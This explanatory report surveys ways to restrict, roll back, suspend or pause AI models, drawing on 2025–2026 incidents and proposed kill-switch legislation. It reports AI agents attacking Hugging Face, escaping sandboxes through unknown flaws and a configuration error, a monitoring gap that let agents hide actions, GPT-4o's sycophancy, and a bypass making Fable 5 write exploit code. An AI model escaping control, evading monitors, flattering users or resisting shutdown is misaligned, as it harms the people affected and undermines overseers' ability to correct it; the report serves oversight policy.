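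In one imagined case, a company lets customers send its model many more requests an hour. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now work continuously, and journalists discover that some of them are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards. Changing how much customers can use the model makes it more or less dangerous, even if its weights stay the same throughout.

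The company could respond quickly because it already had a plan for this kind of misuse, a manager with authority to act, and a list of customers to exempt from any restriction. O'Brien and colleagues treat such preparation as the first of four stages, followed by monitoring, carrying out the restriction, and recovery.

### From one feature to a whole training run

A developer can also return to an earlier version of a model or pause training the next one. The table lists the actions from narrowest to widest. Some of the times are rough estimates, and others come from the cases below.

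| Action | Who can take it | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit a feature or the rate of use | Developer, sometimes the customer | Minutes with an existing control, weeks for a new filter | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Restrict users | Developer, or a cloud company that sells access | Minutes for known accounts, far longer if someone has to check identities | Shuts out some harmless users |
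| Return to an earlier version | Developer | About a day for a very large service | Loses improvements and brings back old faults |
| Suspend a model | Developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours | Every user loses the model |
| Pause training | Developer | Minutes to stop, days or weeks to restart safely | Idle chips and a later next model |

The narrow actions do less damage but usually need more preparation. Suppose the flaw-finding company wants its agents to stop installing fixes on customers' servers but continue searching for flaws. If its engineers set up a separate permission for installing fixes, they can revoke it in minutes. If the agents use one password for everything, the company has to stop the searches too.

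### Noticing a fault and acting on it

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, people took from less than a day to more than a week to recognise the problem after it started.

| Case | Problem begins | Developer or government recognises it | Use or training stops | Use or training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | By 28 April | 29 April for free users | Earlier version takes over at once |
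| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 12 June | 12 June | 1 July |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | By 18 August | 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, after another escape | 20 September 2026 | 20 September | 20 September | 1 October |

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that all free users had the earlier version back and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI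 could act quickly because it still had a working earlier version and users could see the fault for themselves.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards because Anthropic offered it to the public. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 12:25 the next morning, Kahn (2026) had reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that nobody could use either model.

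The government had ordered a restriction only on certain users, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this became a full suspension because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Officials had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after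 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The suspension may not have prevented much harm, because Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. But the company had an interest in that result, and officials had to decide before anyone had finished such tests. If the method had given access to Mythos 5's full abilities, two more weeks of public use could have been very harmful. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. An agreed score might let officials choose a narrower response than they did in June.

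OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to recognise that its own agents were responsible. In response, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Heath reported the pause on 18 August. Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents, which began in April and came to light in July. It then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post.

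OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company halted work with its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until three weeks later, on 23 October.

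During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their closed environments. Some used previously unknown flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but hadn't released the fix, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI could stop its chips in minutes, but it needed days to find and repair weaknesses like this one.

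Outsiders could not confirm all of OpenAI's repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

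A faster off switch would have made little difference in July. If a developer takes nine days to notice a fault and another hour to stop the agents, cutting that hour to one minute shortens the total time by less than half a percent, while noticing the fault a day earlier shortens it by 11%. A fast off switch matters much more when monitors catch the fault within minutes.

### What slows a withdrawal

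Customers may depend on a model for work that they can't easily interrupt. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right to restrict a model in their contracts and to agree in advance on what customers will use instead. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which probably let many of them keep working, though some tasks may have needed the stronger model.

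Stopping abruptly is riskier with agents, because they may be in the middle of changing something. Suppose each of the flaw-finding company's 1,000 agents does 20 jobs a day, and each job takes a customer's server offline for five minutes. About 70 servers are then offline at any moment. If the company cuts off all the agents at once, those servers stay offline until someone restarts them. The company could have ordinary software finish or reverse each change, which would delay the full stop by up to five minutes. It might accept that delay for a minor fault, but not if the agents were attacking the servers.

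Pausing training wastes money if the chips sit idle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal use. Leaving all of that compute idle for 11 days would have cost about $360 million, and many of Anthropic's contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. A pause should cost less than this, because a developer can stop just the dangerous work and use some of the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

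O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may also fall behind less careful competitors. They suggest that developers and regulators agree on common rules for when to restrict a model. Such rules would help most when several companies' models share a fault, since customers who lose access to one unsafe model may otherwise switch to another.

None of these actions works on copies that the developer doesn't control. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop distributing them and warn people about the fault, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. It also can't delete stolen copies of a closed model's weights.

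Open models can also make withdrawing a closed model less effective. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit code in Anthropic's tests. If its weights are public, as those of Kimi K2.6 are, no order to Anthropic or to Kimi's developer could have stopped people from using that ability.

### Removing Claude from the US government

A customer can also decide to replace a model that its developer wants to keep selling. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Kahn. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The military then had to stop using Claude, and defence contractors could no longer use it for government contracts.

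A dispute over permitted uses prompted this, not a technical fault. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use any AI model it bought "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's designation in court in June.

Kahn's account shows how quickly a government can order a replacement. It doesn't show how long agencies take to carry one out, because it mentions no deadline for completing the change and no count of the systems that agencies had moved to other models. The order didn't end all government work with Claude. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them.

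Even when replacing a model only means changing a setting, an agency has to check that the new model does the work properly. Suppose an agency uses Claude in 60 processes and has three teams, each of which needs a week to test a replacement for one process. Testing all 60 would take 20 weeks. If the agency had already tested a second model for its most important work, it could switch that work immediately.

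Defence contractors may also have Claude in software they bought from someone else. Before they can replace Claude, they have to find out where they use it, and some of their suppliers may not know either.

### Who could order a shutdown

The June order against Fable 5 relied on export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its summary *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between doing nothing and forcing a worldwide shutdown.

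The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a dedicated power. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells online access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to remain able to block individual users, end all access, stop inference and shut a system down. The rules could also require milder options, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version.

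After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would carry out the order itself, since the department would have no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also go to court.

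A company that disobeys an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 16% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so a fine alone might not stop a company determined to keep its model running. The government could also ask a court to enforce the law.

The bill's text is narrower than Lieu's description of the power as applying to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue an emergency order only after deciding that an incident had occurred, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The report about Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because it described a way round the safeguards but no harm. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so lawyers could argue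 over whether it still counted as testing after the agents had left the test environment.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack. However, a draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack did not prompt the text. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raises more serious objections in the same article. He doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

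The cases from 2026 support his first point, because OpenAI took more than a week to recognise what its own agents had done, and officials would normally learn of such an attack even later. The dispute over Claude, in which the government penalised a company for the contract terms it wanted, partly supports his second point. But the government has already shown that it will act without a dedicated law. A law with clear triggers and a right of appeal could be harder to misuse than export controls. Anthropic, which objected to the June order, also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

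The bill doesn't mention pausing training. Another proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power might cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did in the summer.

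The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In mid-September, both bills were still waiting for action, and the House was about to leave until after the November elections. WLRN reported that Congress was unlikely to do anything substantial before the elections. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

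### Bringing in experts during a crisis

Officials need experts to judge whether a danger is real before they order a shutdown, and later whether a repair is good enough to end the shutdown. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the US government has some capable teams, including CAISI, but they are often small and overstretched. Most of the relevant experts work for companies, universities and non-profit groups.

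Even the faster routes for hiring AI experts into government often take three to six months. If officials had started hiring an expert on the day of the Fable 5 order, that person would have arrived between mid-September and mid-December. Security clearance can take even longer, and it is open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the AI experts working in the country.

The three most promising ways to hire experts for short-term government work each have a limitation. One lets the government split an expert's salary with their current employer, but excludes people from for-profit companies. Another admits company employees as consultants, but bars them from work that regular staff already do. The third allows a wider range of work but no salary sharing, so an expert might have to accept a large pay cut. Many company researchers also own shares or options in their employer, which can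 create a conflict of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of government work.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Congress would probably have to fund it. In the meantime, agencies could list the experts they already employ and sign contracts that keep outside specialists on call.

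A reserve corps would save the most time on vetting and paperwork, but it would still face conflicts of interest. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, and many other experts work for competitors. In June, an Anthropic employee would have had a reason to get Fable 5 back online, and an OpenAI employee might have had a reason to keep it offline. The corps could ask both for technical advice and leave the decisions to reservists from universities or non-profits. METR and Redwood Research needed only a small team to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so even a few independent experts can be useful if the developer gives them access.
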